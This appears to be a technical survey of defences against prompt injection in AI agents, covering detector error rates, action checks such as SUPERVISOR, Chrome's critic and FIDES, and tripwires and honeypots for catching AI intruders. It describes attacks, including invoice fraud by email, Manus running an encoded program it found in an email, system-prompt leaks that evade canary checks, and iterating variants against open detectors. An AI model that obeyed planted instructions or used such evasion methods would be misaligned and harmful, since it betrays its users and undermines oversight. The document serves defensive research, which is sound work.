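| Prompt Guard | Trained classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Trained classifier | 100% | 100% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa | Trained classifier | 0% | 0% |
| PIShield | Activation-based | 33% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Internal attention patterns | 50% | 31% |

A detector is useless if it flags every thread or none. PIShield is the most usable of these detectors because it raised no false alarms, but it missed two-thirds of the attacks. The DataSentinel result is especially credible because all four researchers behind *LongPIBench* also helped develop DataSentinel.

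Prompt Guard 2 flagged every harmless Enron thread in this test, but only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in Fomin's test, which also included Enron emails. The difference is probably due to the length of the threads, although the two studies may have used different settings.

Splitting a long document into segments doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues tried it, flagging a document if the detector flagged any segment, and found that shorter segments reduced misses but increased false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of n segments with probability

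1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.5% and 40 segments, that is 18%.

Long documents also contain more ordinary instructions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) notes that DataSentinel, Prompt Guard and similar detectors are designed to treat any content containing an instruction as malicious. Business email is full of instructions to people, such as requests to bring a laptop to a meeting. When Kale and Vishwanath inserted such sentences, even their improved probes flagged a third of them in familiar applications.

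### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose a mail provider handles 1,000,000 emails, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of them. It raises 95 correct alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless emails. The share of alarms that are real is

(a × TPR) / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR),

where a is the share of emails that are attacks. Here it comes to 95 out of 5,095, or about 1.9%. Lowering the false-positive rate changes the result dramatically. The last column assumes that a person spends two minutes on each alarm.

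| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35% (BrowseSafe-Guard's rate on HTML pages) | about 13,500 | 0.7% | 453 hours |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 1.9% | 170 hours |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% | 37 hours |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% | 6.5 hours |

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a reviewer would see about 53 false alarms for every real one and could easily start dismissing every alarm. Automatic blocking at that rate would block 5,000 genuine emails to stop 95 attacks. At a rate of 0.01%, about half the alarms are real, and one person can review them all in a day.

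The defender should therefore set the threshold by the number of false alarms the organisation can handle, then measure the share of attacks the detector still catches, which may be far below 95%. If lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% reduces the true-positive rate to 60%, the detector misses 40 in every 100 attacks instead of 5. That could still be the better choice if the alternative is a queue of alerts that nobody reads.

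To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a defender would need to test about 30,000 harmless emails with no false alarms. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 harmless queries to set its threshold for a false-positive rate of at most 1%, which is too few to measure a rate of 0.01%. The test emails should come from the organisation's own mail, because the rate can change between settings. When Kale and Vishwanath set a threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs and then moved their probes to new applications, the actual rate was between 1% and 7%, depending on the model.

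A second automated check, or judge, can reduce reviewers' workload. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the first detector raises 5,095 alarms. A judge that takes a second per email could examine them all in about 85 minutes, and people would see only the emails that it also flags. The judge might make the same mistakes as the first detector, though, because both read the same text.

Reviewing borderline scores doesn't catch attacks that a detector confidently mistakes for harmless content, because it gives them very low scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) proposes measuring how confident detectors are when they miss an attack.

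### Attackers who test against the detector

All the rates so far come from tests on fixed sets of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Few later detectors have faced a comparable test. Kale and Vishwanath state that they didn't study adaptive attacks, as does Fomin. Munirathinam ran a small test on one of his newer detectors, which looks for sequences of words similar to known attacks. It caught 19 of 20 inputs at first, but none after he revised them to evade it. A second detector, based on changes in writing style, fell from catching 100% to zero. His full set of detectors caught all 20 of the inputs that evaded the second one, but he had revised those inputs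 to evade only that detector, so the test doesn't show how well the full set would work against an attacker who targets all of it.

Chen and colleagues tested injections on agents rather than detectors. Injections copied unchanged from real web pages achieved the attacker's goal in at most 4% of tasks. When the injections were revised using feedback from each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models.

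An imperfect detector can still hinder attackers. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, and most of the injections researchers have found on the web are crude. Attackers lose time when they have to revise a message repeatedly, and each failed attempt can reveal a sending domain or a payment account to the defender.

A detector helps less when the attacker can easily try again. If an attacker tries 64 variants of an attack, and the detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the probability that it catches them all is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Sending 64 variants to a monitored mailbox risks alerting the defender, but anyone can download an open detector such as Prompt Guard 2 and test variants in private. Once one passes, the attacker can send it to every organisation that uses the same detector with the same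 settings.

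## Checking an agent's actions against the user's request

An action check tests whether what the agent is about to do follows from the user's request. A classifier instead has to judge from the invoice email's text whether the new bank details are false. The attacker can keep rewording the email, but the fraud succeeds only if the agent saves or uses the attacker's account number. A check at that point doesn't depend on the email's wording, so it can catch an attack whose text looks harmless.

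This check can detect an attack only if the agent takes a harmful action. If the employee's assistant just summarises her email and repeats the attacker's claim of urgency, its one action is the summary she requested, so the check finds nothing wrong.

### Four steps before the action

The software records the user's request before the agent opens any email or web page. If a model restates the task after the attacker's text is in the prompt, it may give the attacker's version.

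Next, the software works out what the task permits. If the user asks the agent to "pay this morning's invoices", the agent may read the inbox, look up suppliers and make payments, but it has no reason to send files outside the company. "Deal with this morning's invoices" is harder to interpret because it doesn't specify whether the agent may update a supplier's bank details. Interpreting a request narrowly stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

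The software then compares each proposed action with those permissions. The comparison has to cover the action's details, since a payment to the supplier and a payment to the attacker may differ only in the account number. Finally, the software allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

A test of the AI agent Manus shows why these checks have to happen before the agent acts. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction to a Gmail account that Manus could read. Manus began to follow the instruction, but a security mechanism detected the danger and interrupted it. The researchers then disguised a small test program in an obscure encoding. Manus decoded the program, ran it and warned the user afterwards.

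The program was harmless, and Salt Labs says the attack no longer works. But a late warning can't undo a payment or retrieve a file the agent has already sent. Manus's safeguard also depended on recognising hostile content. A rule against running code taken from an email would have stopped the program however the researchers disguised it.

### SUPERVISOR's two checks

Wu and colleagues, who designed the AgentBait attacks, also built a defence called SUPERVISOR. It sits between the part of a web agent that chooses actions and the part that carries them out. Its two checks correspond to AgentBait's two variables, environment consistency and intention consistency.

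For the environment check, the software extracts facts from the background information in the agent's prompt, for example that a reply should go to hr@company.com. When the agent reaches a button or form, the software extracts the labels and text from the surrounding part of the page. A language model receives this text, the recorded facts and the proposed action, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a short reason. The check should therefore stop a reply to hrs@company.com. SUPERVISOR can also send links to outside reputation services, but the researchers left this feature off because they hosted the test pages themselves.

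The intention check begins before the agent starts work. A model receives only the user's request and sets two limits, one for the agent's actions and one for what it may type:

| Level | Actions | Typed input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Browsing and navigation | Generic text, such as a search term |
| 1 | Risky clicks, such as downloads or authorisations | Personal information, such as a phone number |
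| 2 | Changing or submitting content | Sensitive identifiers, such as financial credentials |

Many agents record every interaction as a "click", whether it opens a page or downloads a program. SUPERVISOR therefore uses a model to infer from the page's code what each click would do. Another model classifies the text the agent is about to type. If the action or the text exceeds its limit, SUPERVISOR blocks the step and logs the reason.

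To save time, SUPERVISOR runs these checks only when new buttons or fields appear or the agent attempts a sensitive operation. It then executes or blocks the action, and cannot ask the user.

In one test, the agent's prompt stated that a job application required no sensitive information. After the agent clicked "Quick Application", a pop-up matching the site's design requested an ID number. SUPERVISOR detected the contradiction and blocked the step, while the four other defences in the comparison allowed it.

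### What the 78.1% measures

Wu and colleagues report that SUPERVISOR reduced attack success rates "by up to 78.1% on average". This is a relative reduction, averaged over five agent frameworks and measured against the same frameworks with no defence, not the share of attacks that SUPERVISOR detected. Without a defence, 67.5% of attacks succeeded, so a 78.1% reduction leaves about 15% succeeding. In a second test, on 100 of the tasks, 17.3% still succeeded, with rates from 9.3% for the framework SeeAct to 26.0% for Browser Use.

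The next best defence, AGrail, also checks actions against permissions and reduced attack success by 63.9%. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt helped least.

SUPERVISOR interfered little with ordinary work. On 500 harmless tasks from WebVoyager, a general benchmark for web agents, the average completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0% with SUPERVISOR and to 72.4% with AGrail. Tasks took 7.7% longer on average with SUPERVISOR. The researchers give no separate result for harmless tasks that involve payments, where a mistaken block could do the most harm.

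The attack results probably overstate how well SUPERVISOR works, because the researchers used the same definition to build both the attacks and the defence. Every AgentBait attack violates environment or intention consistency, and SUPERVISOR checks for exactly those violations. The test prompts also contain unusually helpful information. One includes a statement that the official website doesn't offer a product at such a discount and an instruction not to disclose sensitive data, and few people would think to give a shopping agent either.

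The researchers examined 50 attacks that got past SUPERVISOR. In some, the model overlooked a contradiction on a text-heavy page. In others, the request, such as "complete the form", was too vague, and SUPERVISOR set its limits too high. It also misclassified some inputs, treating "my office address" as generic text.

Wu and colleagues blame these failures on language models' uncertain reasoning rather than on SUPERVISOR's design. But when they ran SUPERVISOR with seven models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, the average attack success rate stayed between 16.6% and 18.2%. If weak reasoning were the main problem, GPT-5 should have done noticeably better than Qwen3-8B. Some of the remaining attacks may succeed because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to rule them out, a problem that a better model can't fix.

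An attacker could also write text aimed at SUPERVISOR itself, since its environment check reads part of the page. The researchers didn't test attacks adapted to the defence.

### A separate model in Chrome

Google tried to avoid that weakness when it designed an agent for its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model called the User Alignment Critic. The agent's main model reads web pages and proposes an action. The critic receives information about the proposed action, but not the unfiltered page content, and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the main model gets feedback and tries another plan. If it fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user.

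Suppose the accounts agent runs in Chrome, and the invoice email contains a hidden instruction to send the company's supplier list to an outside address. The critic can veto that action because it has nothing to do with paying invoices. The critic never receives the hidden instruction, so the attacker can't use it to influence the critic's decision.

The attacker still has some influence, because the main model writes its proposal after reading the email. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly". The critic also lacks information it might need. If the agent proposes to pay the invoice, the action fits the user's goal, but the critic can't check who owns the account unless the software also gives it the supplier's records.

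Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use. In the full design, a separate function that isn't exposed to web content decides which sites are relevant to the task, and whether the agent may only read each one or also click and type there. The first version keeps a single list of sites where the agent may read, click and type. Another rule limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an agent can leak private text by putting it in an address it opens. SUPERVISOR, by contrast, classifies navigation as low-risk.

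These restrictions make it harder for the agent to carry data to an attacker's site. They don't prevent the invoice fraud, because the agent would pay through the company's own banking or accounting site, which it needs for the task. Chrome tries to pause and get the user's permission before a payment, so the outcome may depend on whether the employee notices the fraud at that point.

Parker doesn't report how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it vetoes. Google Cloud says the critic "instantly" vetoes an attempt to hijack the agent, but that describes the intended behaviour and isn't a test result.

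### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow tracking checks an agent's actions without using a model to judge them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that labels all the data an agent handles. Ordinary program code checks the labels before any consequential action.

One label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The user's request is trusted and an email from outside is not. Anything the agent derives from both is untrusted:

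T ⊔ U = U,

where ⊔ means "combined with". A second label lists the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out two rules that use these labels:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may act only if it made the decision from trusted data, and if every detail that the policy marks as critical is also trusted.
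- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Actions with consequences, such as payments, must satisfy the trusted-action rule. An action that sends data out can satisfy either rule. If an action doesn't satisfy the required rule, the software blocks it or refers it to a person.

Applying the first rule naively would make an agent almost useless for email, because everything the model decides after an untrusted message enters the prompt counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores such messages in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. A second model, which has no tools, can read the contents and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a number. The main model can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

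Suppose the employee asks her agent to pay a named supplier's latest invoice. The agent can leave the email in a variable and take the account number from the company's supplier records, which the software labels as trusted. The policy requires a trusted account number but accepts an amount from the email. The money goes to the supplier's existing account, so the attacker gets nothing. If the agent tries to use the account number from the email, the software stops the payment. This protection works whether or not the email contains a hidden line, and nobody has to recognise the email as a fraud.

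With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Without its policy checks, it was vulnerable, like the other designs in the comparison, so hiding data in variables was not enough on its own. The result also depends on correct labels. If anyone can edit the supplier records, an attacker can enter a false account number, which the software will treat as trusted.

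Kolluri and colleagues report that agents with defences of this kind completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a task as failed if the protected agent needs a person's approval, while the unprotected agent can do anything without approval. Developers often make agents ask before consequential actions anyway, and the labels can show when asking is unnecessary.

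The researchers therefore counted the approvals that agents needed on completed tasks. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. The researchers ran these tests without attacks and assumed the user would approve every request. The results show how often an agent interrupts its user, but not whether the user would spot a fraudulent payment.

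### The right invoice and the wrong account

The hardest attacks to stop are those in which the harmful action closely resembles the one the user wants. None of these researchers tested their design on invoice fraud, but the designs suggest how each would respond:

| Proposed action | SUPERVISOR | Chrome's critic | Information-flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the supplier list to an outsider | May allow it, because a payment task already needs high limits | Should veto it as unrelated to the task | Block it or ask, if the outsider may not read the list and the agent has read the email |
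| Save the email's account number in the supplier records | May allow it unless the prompt contains the correct number | May veto it if the user mentioned only payments | Block it or ask, because the number came from an email |
| Pay the invoice to the email's account number | Could block it if the prompt contains the correct number | May approve it, because a payment fits the request | Block it or ask, for the same reason |

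SUPERVISOR's intention check can't tell the right payment from the wrong one, because both submit content and involve similar financial details. Only the environment check could catch the difference, by comparing the account number with a correct one.

If the prompt contains the supplier's correct account number, this fraud matches the pattern in which AgentBait succeeded most often without a defence, at 81.0%. Wu and colleagues don't report SUPERVISOR's results for that pattern separately. If the prompt doesn't contain the number, the false notice contradicts nothing the agent has been given, and the payment is what the user asked for. This is the only combination AgentBait leaves out, so SUPERVISOR's results don't cover an accounts agent that has no independent record of the supplier's bank details.

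Information-flow tracking does better here because it requires the account number to come from a trusted source. On their own, the fixed answer formats in FIDES can prevent an email from passing a sentence of instructions to the main model, but they can't prevent it from passing a false account number, which has the same format as a real one.

The method also works less well when the request is vague. If a user asks the agent to "deal with this morning's invoices", the agent may have to read the emails to find out what the invoices require. Every payment it then decides on would need approval, including the legitimate ones.

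PRUDENTIA can reduce those interruptions by letting the user endorse a message, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, endorsing an email that lists ten jobs replaces ten separate approvals. But endorsing the invoice email would be risky. If the employee did so because she recognised the supplier's name, the false account number would become trusted too, and the agent could then save it and pay the attacker without asking again.

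Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket permission for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The same is true of bank details, so the employee should approve the specific account number rather than the whole email.

The software will also stop a supplier's genuine change of bank, because the real notice arrives by email and gets the same "untrusted" label as a fraudulent one. Someone has to confirm the new account number through a channel that the email's sender doesn't control before adding it to the trusted records.

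## Planting tripwires and recognising AI attackers

Classifiers and action checks have to separate attacks from legitimate messages and actions that look much the same. A tripwire avoids most of that problem because it has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious.

Suppose the company's security team leaves a false password for a payments site in the employee's mailbox. If a hidden instruction makes her agent search the mailbox for passwords and send them to an attacker, the false one will probably go with the rest. The team can spot it in the agent's outgoing message, or later when someone tries to log in with it. The invoice fraud wouldn't set off this alarm, because that attacker wants a new account number in the supplier records and doesn't need passwords. A tripwire catches only attackers who touch it, so a month without alarms doesn't rule out an attack.

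### Choosing, placing and replacing a tripwire

| Tripwire | What the defender plants | What sets it off | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credential (honeytoken) | A password or key that opens nothing | An agent outputs it, or someone tries to use it | In an agent's output, probably a deceived agent. At a login page, an intruder who may be a person or an AI |
| Marker string (canary) | A random string in an agent's instructions or in a private file | The string appears in output | An agent that has leaked the surrounding text |
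| Decoy tool | An extra entry in an agent's list of tools | The agent calls it | A deceived agent, or a confused one |
| Decoy system (honeypot) | A server or application that nobody needs | Someone connects to it | A human or AI intruder, with further tests needed to say which |

Researchers use these names loosely, and some call false credentials canaries too.

The defender should choose a tripwire that resembles what an attacker would want. A company that fears the theft of its bank passwords should plant fake bank passwords, and one that wants to keep an agent's instructions secret should put a marker string in them.

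A tripwire has to be somewhere an attacker will look and ordinary users won't. An employee who could mistake a false password for a real one will eventually try it and cause a false alarm. Defenders can borrow two checks from *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents react to decoys planted in web pages. Its software rejects a decoy address that clashes with a real one, and it opens the page in a browser to confirm that the decoy is there.

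Each mailbox should contain a different false password, so that a login attempt shows which mailbox the password came from. The defender also has to watch every route the password could leave by, including the text of the agent's emails and its replies to the user. Backup programs and the company's own security scanners may access decoys too, so the defender needs a record of which programs do. Setting off the alarm on purpose from time to time confirms that it still works.

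A decoy needs replacing once an intruder has touched it or its details have become public. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026) describe deception as losing value with each use, because the technique becomes better known. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys.

### Why Vigil and Rebuff missed the leaks

DataSentinel uses known-answer detection, which raises an alarm if a secret key is missing from the model's output. A marker string works the opposite way, raising an alarm if it appears in the output.

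*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested the marker checks in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff. Both tools put a random string, the marker, in front of the agent's system instructions, which the developer writes and the user isn't meant to see. If the marker appears in a reply, the tool treats that as evidence that someone has made the model reveal those instructions.

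The researchers built a GPT-3.5 agent that answers questions about documents. They wrote 11,000 prompts that reliably made it reveal its instructions, 1,000 for each of 11 techniques or combinations of techniques. Vigil's default check detected none of these leaks. Rebuff's detected about 1% of the leaks for four of the 11 and none for the other seven.

Both checks depend on the model copying the string, so a model that leaves it out can reveal every sentence of its instructions without setting off the alarm. Two further tests suggest that this is what happened. Gakh and Bahsi moved Vigil's string from the front to between the second and third sentences, and the check still detected nothing, so the position alone wasn't the cause. They then changed Rebuff's check by adding a line at the end of the instructions, telling the model that the string was a secret to include only when someone asked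 for the instructions. Detection rose to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the technique. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 hadn't treated the meaningless string as part of the text it was repeating until the added line specified when to include it.

The improved check still needs the model's cooperation, and an attacker who knows about the added line could ask for everything except the secret. The check was least effective against the simplest attacks, catching 41% of plain requests for the instructions.

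These results apply to early versions of two tools on an old model. Rebuff's project has been archived since May 2025, according to Munirathinam. But the failure would have been easy to find by leaking the instructions on purpose and looking for the string. Any developer can run this test with the model and prompt they use. Marker strings in private files need the same test, because an agent that summarises a file instead of copying it will probably drop the string.

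### Does a call to a decoy tool prove an attack?

An agent's software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description. Some of these can be decoys that do nothing, and Munirathinam's own security tool includes a detector that raises an alarm if the agent calls one. The detector has five default decoy names, such as "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". This method is suited to catching an attacker who plants an instruction in an email without knowing which tools the agent has. The deceived agent has to pick a tool itself, and it may choose one that seems to hand over secret keys.

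Munirathinam claims that an operator can treat any such call as a confirmed injection "with one hundred percent precision", meaning that the detector never raises a false alarm. He argues that no harmless request leads to these tools, which is an assumption about how agents behave. His 20 reported tests of the detector check that its code recognises a decoy's name in text and in the various formats that agent software uses for tool calls. They don't measure how often a working agent calls a decoy, and he has postponed adding the detector to his benchmark.

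A confused but uncompromised agent could plausibly call a decoy tool. Suppose the employee asks why a payment failed, and the accounting tool returns only an error code. The agent might then try "internal_debug_console", another of the default decoys, because its name suggests it could explain the error. An agent might also call a decoy because a user asked it to try every tool. If the user is deliberately attempting something forbidden, the alarm is justified, but there has been no injection.

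Indirect evidence suggests that agents touch decoys while doing legitimate work. Golinelli and colleagues gave agents 11 web security challenges that require finding a hidden code by exploiting a weakness in a site. They ran six models on the original challenges, then ran the strongest on versions with decoys added. Some decoys were instructions, but others were only false evidence, such as a note giving the address of an admin page unrelated to the solution. The decoys sometimes made no difference, but sometimes agents followed them or submitted false codes. Agents that still found the right code typically needed about 20 more turns.

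Those agents weren't working for an attacker, yet they touched things that a defender might regard as proof of an attack. This result may not apply to decoy tools, because the pages drew the agents' attention to the decoys and a security agent is supposed to explore. An accounts agent has less reason to call an unused tool on its list.

Even rare mistakes matter if attacks are also rare. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 harmless tasks a month and calls a decoy in 1 of every 10,000, producing 10 false alarms. If attackers hijack the agent 20 times that month and it calls the decoy in a quarter of those cases, there are 5 real alarms. The precision, or share of alarms that are real, is then 5 in 15, or 33%. The decoy also misses 15 of the 20 attacks.

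A developer could measure the false-alarm rate by running the agent on harmless tasks and counting calls to the decoy. If the agent makes no such calls in 3,000 tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The tasks should include broken tools and missing permissions, since an agent is most likely to look for alternatives when its usual tools fail.

Munirathinam's detector also raises an alarm, with 95% confidence, when a text merely mentions a decoy's name. An email from a software supplier about a real tool called "admin_shell" would set it off. Operators can replace the default names and have good reason to, because anyone can read them in the published code.

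### False credentials that an intruder can't pick out

A false credential works only if the intruder might choose it. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, study agents whose prompts contain passwords and keys alongside untrusted content. They calculate the chance of catching an attacker who makes the agent leak one of the credentials in its prompt, chosen at random:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

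Here m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of decoys, and β is the probability that the detector misses a leaked decoy.

Suppose there are 20 real credentials and 5 decoys, and the detector never misses. An intruder who takes one credential at random touches a decoy 20% of the time. An intruder who takes three different ones at random has a 20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23, or about 50%, chance of avoiding every decoy, and so about a 50% chance of touching at least one. The table extends this calculation, and all its numbers are illustrative.

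| Decoys among 20 real credentials | Intruder tries 1 | Intruder tries 3 | Intruder tries 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 33% | 72% | 89% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

If the intruder can tell the decoys from the real credentials, every figure in the table falls to zero. Partial recognition is nearly as bad. An intruder who rules out four of the five decoys and tries three of the remaining credentials has a 14% chance of trying the last decoy.

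Chauhan and Revankar warn that the odds can fall sharply if the prompt links a particular credential to a working tool, for example by labelling it as the database key. In their prototype, the software that runs the tools takes real credentials from a separate store, and the decoys go into the text that the model reads. A company that could keep every real credential out of that text would have m = 0. Any credential the agent leaked would then be a decoy, useless to the attacker.

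To make the decoys look real, the researchers count how often each character follows another in genuine credentials of the same format, then generate new strings with similar patterns. They add random noise to the counts, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one credential. This method improves on filling in a template, but it can't reproduce a checksum, because a checksum depends on the whole string and the method only uses pairs of characters. An intruder who can verify the checksum could discard decoys that fail it.

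The defender calibrates the detector that searches the agent's output for leaked decoys by running it on a set of harmless outputs and setting the threshold so that it would flag only a chosen share of them, say 1%. This avoids guessing the threshold, but it works only if later outputs resemble those in the set. On the researchers' small set of scenarios, the detector found every leak and raised no false alarms. It did equally well without calibration, so the test doesn't show that calibration improves detection.

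Their study also leaves out credentials that an agent passes to a tool, such as a password it emails to an attacker. To catch these, a defender would have to search the contents of tool calls too. Attackers can also have the agent encode a credential, or leak it a character at a time over a long conversation. On a set of attacks that included encoded leaks, a plain text search had an AUROC of 0.73. The researchers therefore add a running estimate of how much a conversation has revealed, which they tested on 50 conversations they wrote themselves.

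### Making a false credential fit the company

The names around a credential can also give a decoy away. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes software that builds decoys from details of the organisation, such as its internet domain, the names of its services and the region where it rents servers. A template might produce a cloud-storage key with the username "admin" and an address at example.com. For an imaginary payments company, the software instead attaches the key to an account with a name like "payflow_payments_api_deploy".

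Weinberg generated 32 decoys with PHANTOM and 32 from templates, covering eight kinds of credential in four fictional organisations. He gave each decoy a believability score from 0 to 1 that combined correct format, fit with the organisation, realistic randomness and acceptance by human reviewers. PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778 and the templates' averaged 0.576. Leaving aside reviewer acceptance, most of the gap came from fit with the organisation. PHANTOM also scored somewhat higher for realistic randomness, and both methods mostly got the format right.

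These scores don't show that PHANTOM would fool anyone. The paper reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people took part. A program counted a decoy as accepted if its believability score reached 0.65. The program gives higher scores to decoys that contain the organisation's own terms, which PHANTOM inserts by design, so the high scores were largely a result of how the test was set up. It also checks that a key for Amazon's cloud service has 17 characters after its four-letter prefix, and PHANTOM generates keys of that length. Amazon's keys normally have 16, so an intruder who counted the characters could identify the decoy.

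Weinberg also simulated three scanning programs, which flagged PHANTOM's decoys with an average probability of 13.0%, compared with 39.1% for the templates. He treats the lower probability as better resistance to detection. It may not be an advantage against every intruder, because these programs are designed to find exposed credentials, and an intruder who uses one to search a company's files will miss a decoy that it doesn't flag.

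The two projects address different weaknesses, since Chauhan and Revankar imitate the characters of a credential and Weinberg imitates its surroundings. A company could combine the two methods and test the decoys by asking its own security staff to pick them out of a list that also contains real credentials, because an intruder can probably spot any decoy that the staff can.

### Decoy systems that keep an intruder busy

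A decoy system lets the defender observe more than a single password does. A company could set up a fake supplier portal that no employee or supplier uses and record everything that visitors try. Simple decoys return fixed responses and are easy to recognise. More realistic ones have traditionally needed real computing resources, which an intruder might take over.

A language model can run a decoy by making up convincing responses, without giving the intruder access to anything real. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) tested this with 16 simulated web applications. Five inexpensive models generated the applications' responses, and AI hacking agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, attacked them with a specific goal such as changing an administrator's password. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests per attack to these decoys, compared with 30.7 to simple decoys that followed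 fixed rules.

The agents could report that they had found a honeypot and leave, but in most tests they did so "well below 40%" of the time. The tests were hard on the decoys in one respect, because the instructions raised the possibility of a decoy, which a real intruder might not think of. The researchers also ran the agents against working applications to check how often the agents mistook them for decoys. On average, the decoys cost less to run than the agents attacking them.

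A visit to such a decoy is strong evidence of an intruder only if the company's own agents and scanners have no reason to visit. It doesn't show whether the intruder is a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent.

### Telling an AI intruder from a person

Decoys designed to expose AI intruders date from late 2024. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research put honeypots on the public internet to observe attackers driven by language models, as Munirathinam recounts. The honeypots used planted text to make AI agents reveal themselves. At about the same time, Pasquini and two co-authors used planted text to make attacking agents sabotage their own work. Both projects turn indirect prompt injection against the attacker. An ordinary script can't understand the planted instruction and a person has no reason to obey it, so a response that follows it points to a language model.

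Newer models have become harder to expose this way. Pasquini and colleagues, now including Reworr, compared planted text with a less conspicuous method on a decoy server. One version contained a well-known published injection with instructions to send the name of the agent's model to a particular address. Another required every visitor to state the model's name when connecting, as if this were an ordinary technical setting. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, attacked each version three times.

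Agents gave their model's true name in 14 of 15 runs with the required setting, but in none of the 30 with the planted text, including those with a variant that addressed the agent by another model's name. In the planted-text runs, agents sent something to the address 27 times, but it was an empty message, a placeholder or the wrong name the text had given them. Such a response could still expose an AI agent without identifying its model, but it isn't conclusive because a human intruder might also send a test message to an unfamiliar address.

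Planted text can also reveal the decoy. Every agent that encountered it recognised it as prompt injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent then described the server as a honeypot or trap because of it. No agent treated the required setting as hostile during the attack, although 2 of 9 called it suspicious when interviewed afterwards. The injection was a standard one from a public benchmark, and a new one might have been harder to spot.

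Response time is another clue. In one run the researchers published, the model Kimi K3 had to explain which checks it had made before a software update. It sent about 60 words of relevant prose less than five seconds after its previous request. A person typing 40 words a minute would need a minute and a half. An ordinary script can also reply quickly, but it can't write a relevant explanation in answer to an unexpected question, so a reply that is both fast and relevant is better evidence of an AI agent than either quality alone. A slow reply shows little, because an agent may pause between steps, and a person can have a chatbot write the text and then paste it.

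These experiments are not enough to estimate an error rate for this reasoning, because Pasquini and colleagues tested no human attackers and used timing only to identify the software an AI agent runs on.

### Identifying the model and its software

Developers call the software around an agent's model a harness. Attackers sometimes accidentally reveal which model and harness they use. In one campaign, Unit 42 identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent from files the attacker had left unprotected. Pasquini and colleagues want defenders to be able to identify the model and harness using only what the agent sends to a decoy.

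Their decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as keys for deploying software, and require the agent to supply information to get it, starting with the name of its model. Many agents first give the names of retired models, so the decoy rejects names on a list of common false answers and asks again. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six retired names, which the decoy rejected, before giving its own. The researchers accept the first name that has the right format and isn't on the list. This rule identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

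The agent must then write several short texts, such as a risk assessment or a plan for undoing a change. The classifier breaks each text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the less common ones. It averages the results for the whole attack, compares the average with samples from known models, and picks the model with the most similar profile. The defender uses this result when the agent hasn't given a usable name.

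The main experiment covered 15 models and seven kinds of attack task, with six simulated attacks for each pairing of model and harness. A random guess would be correct about 7% of the time.

| What the defender identifies | Evidence used | Sample | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Declared name | 15 models, three decoys | 84–90% |
| Model | Writing | 15 models, two decoys | 36–54% |
| Model | Name, then writing if there is no usable name | 15 models, two decoys | 90–92% |
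| Model, when told to lie | Name, then writing | 6 models, one decoy | 8% |
| Model, when told to lie | Writing | 6 models, one decoy | 77% |
| Harness | Declared name | Two decoys | 81–85% |
| Harness | How it handles requests | 4 harnesses, one decoy | 92% |

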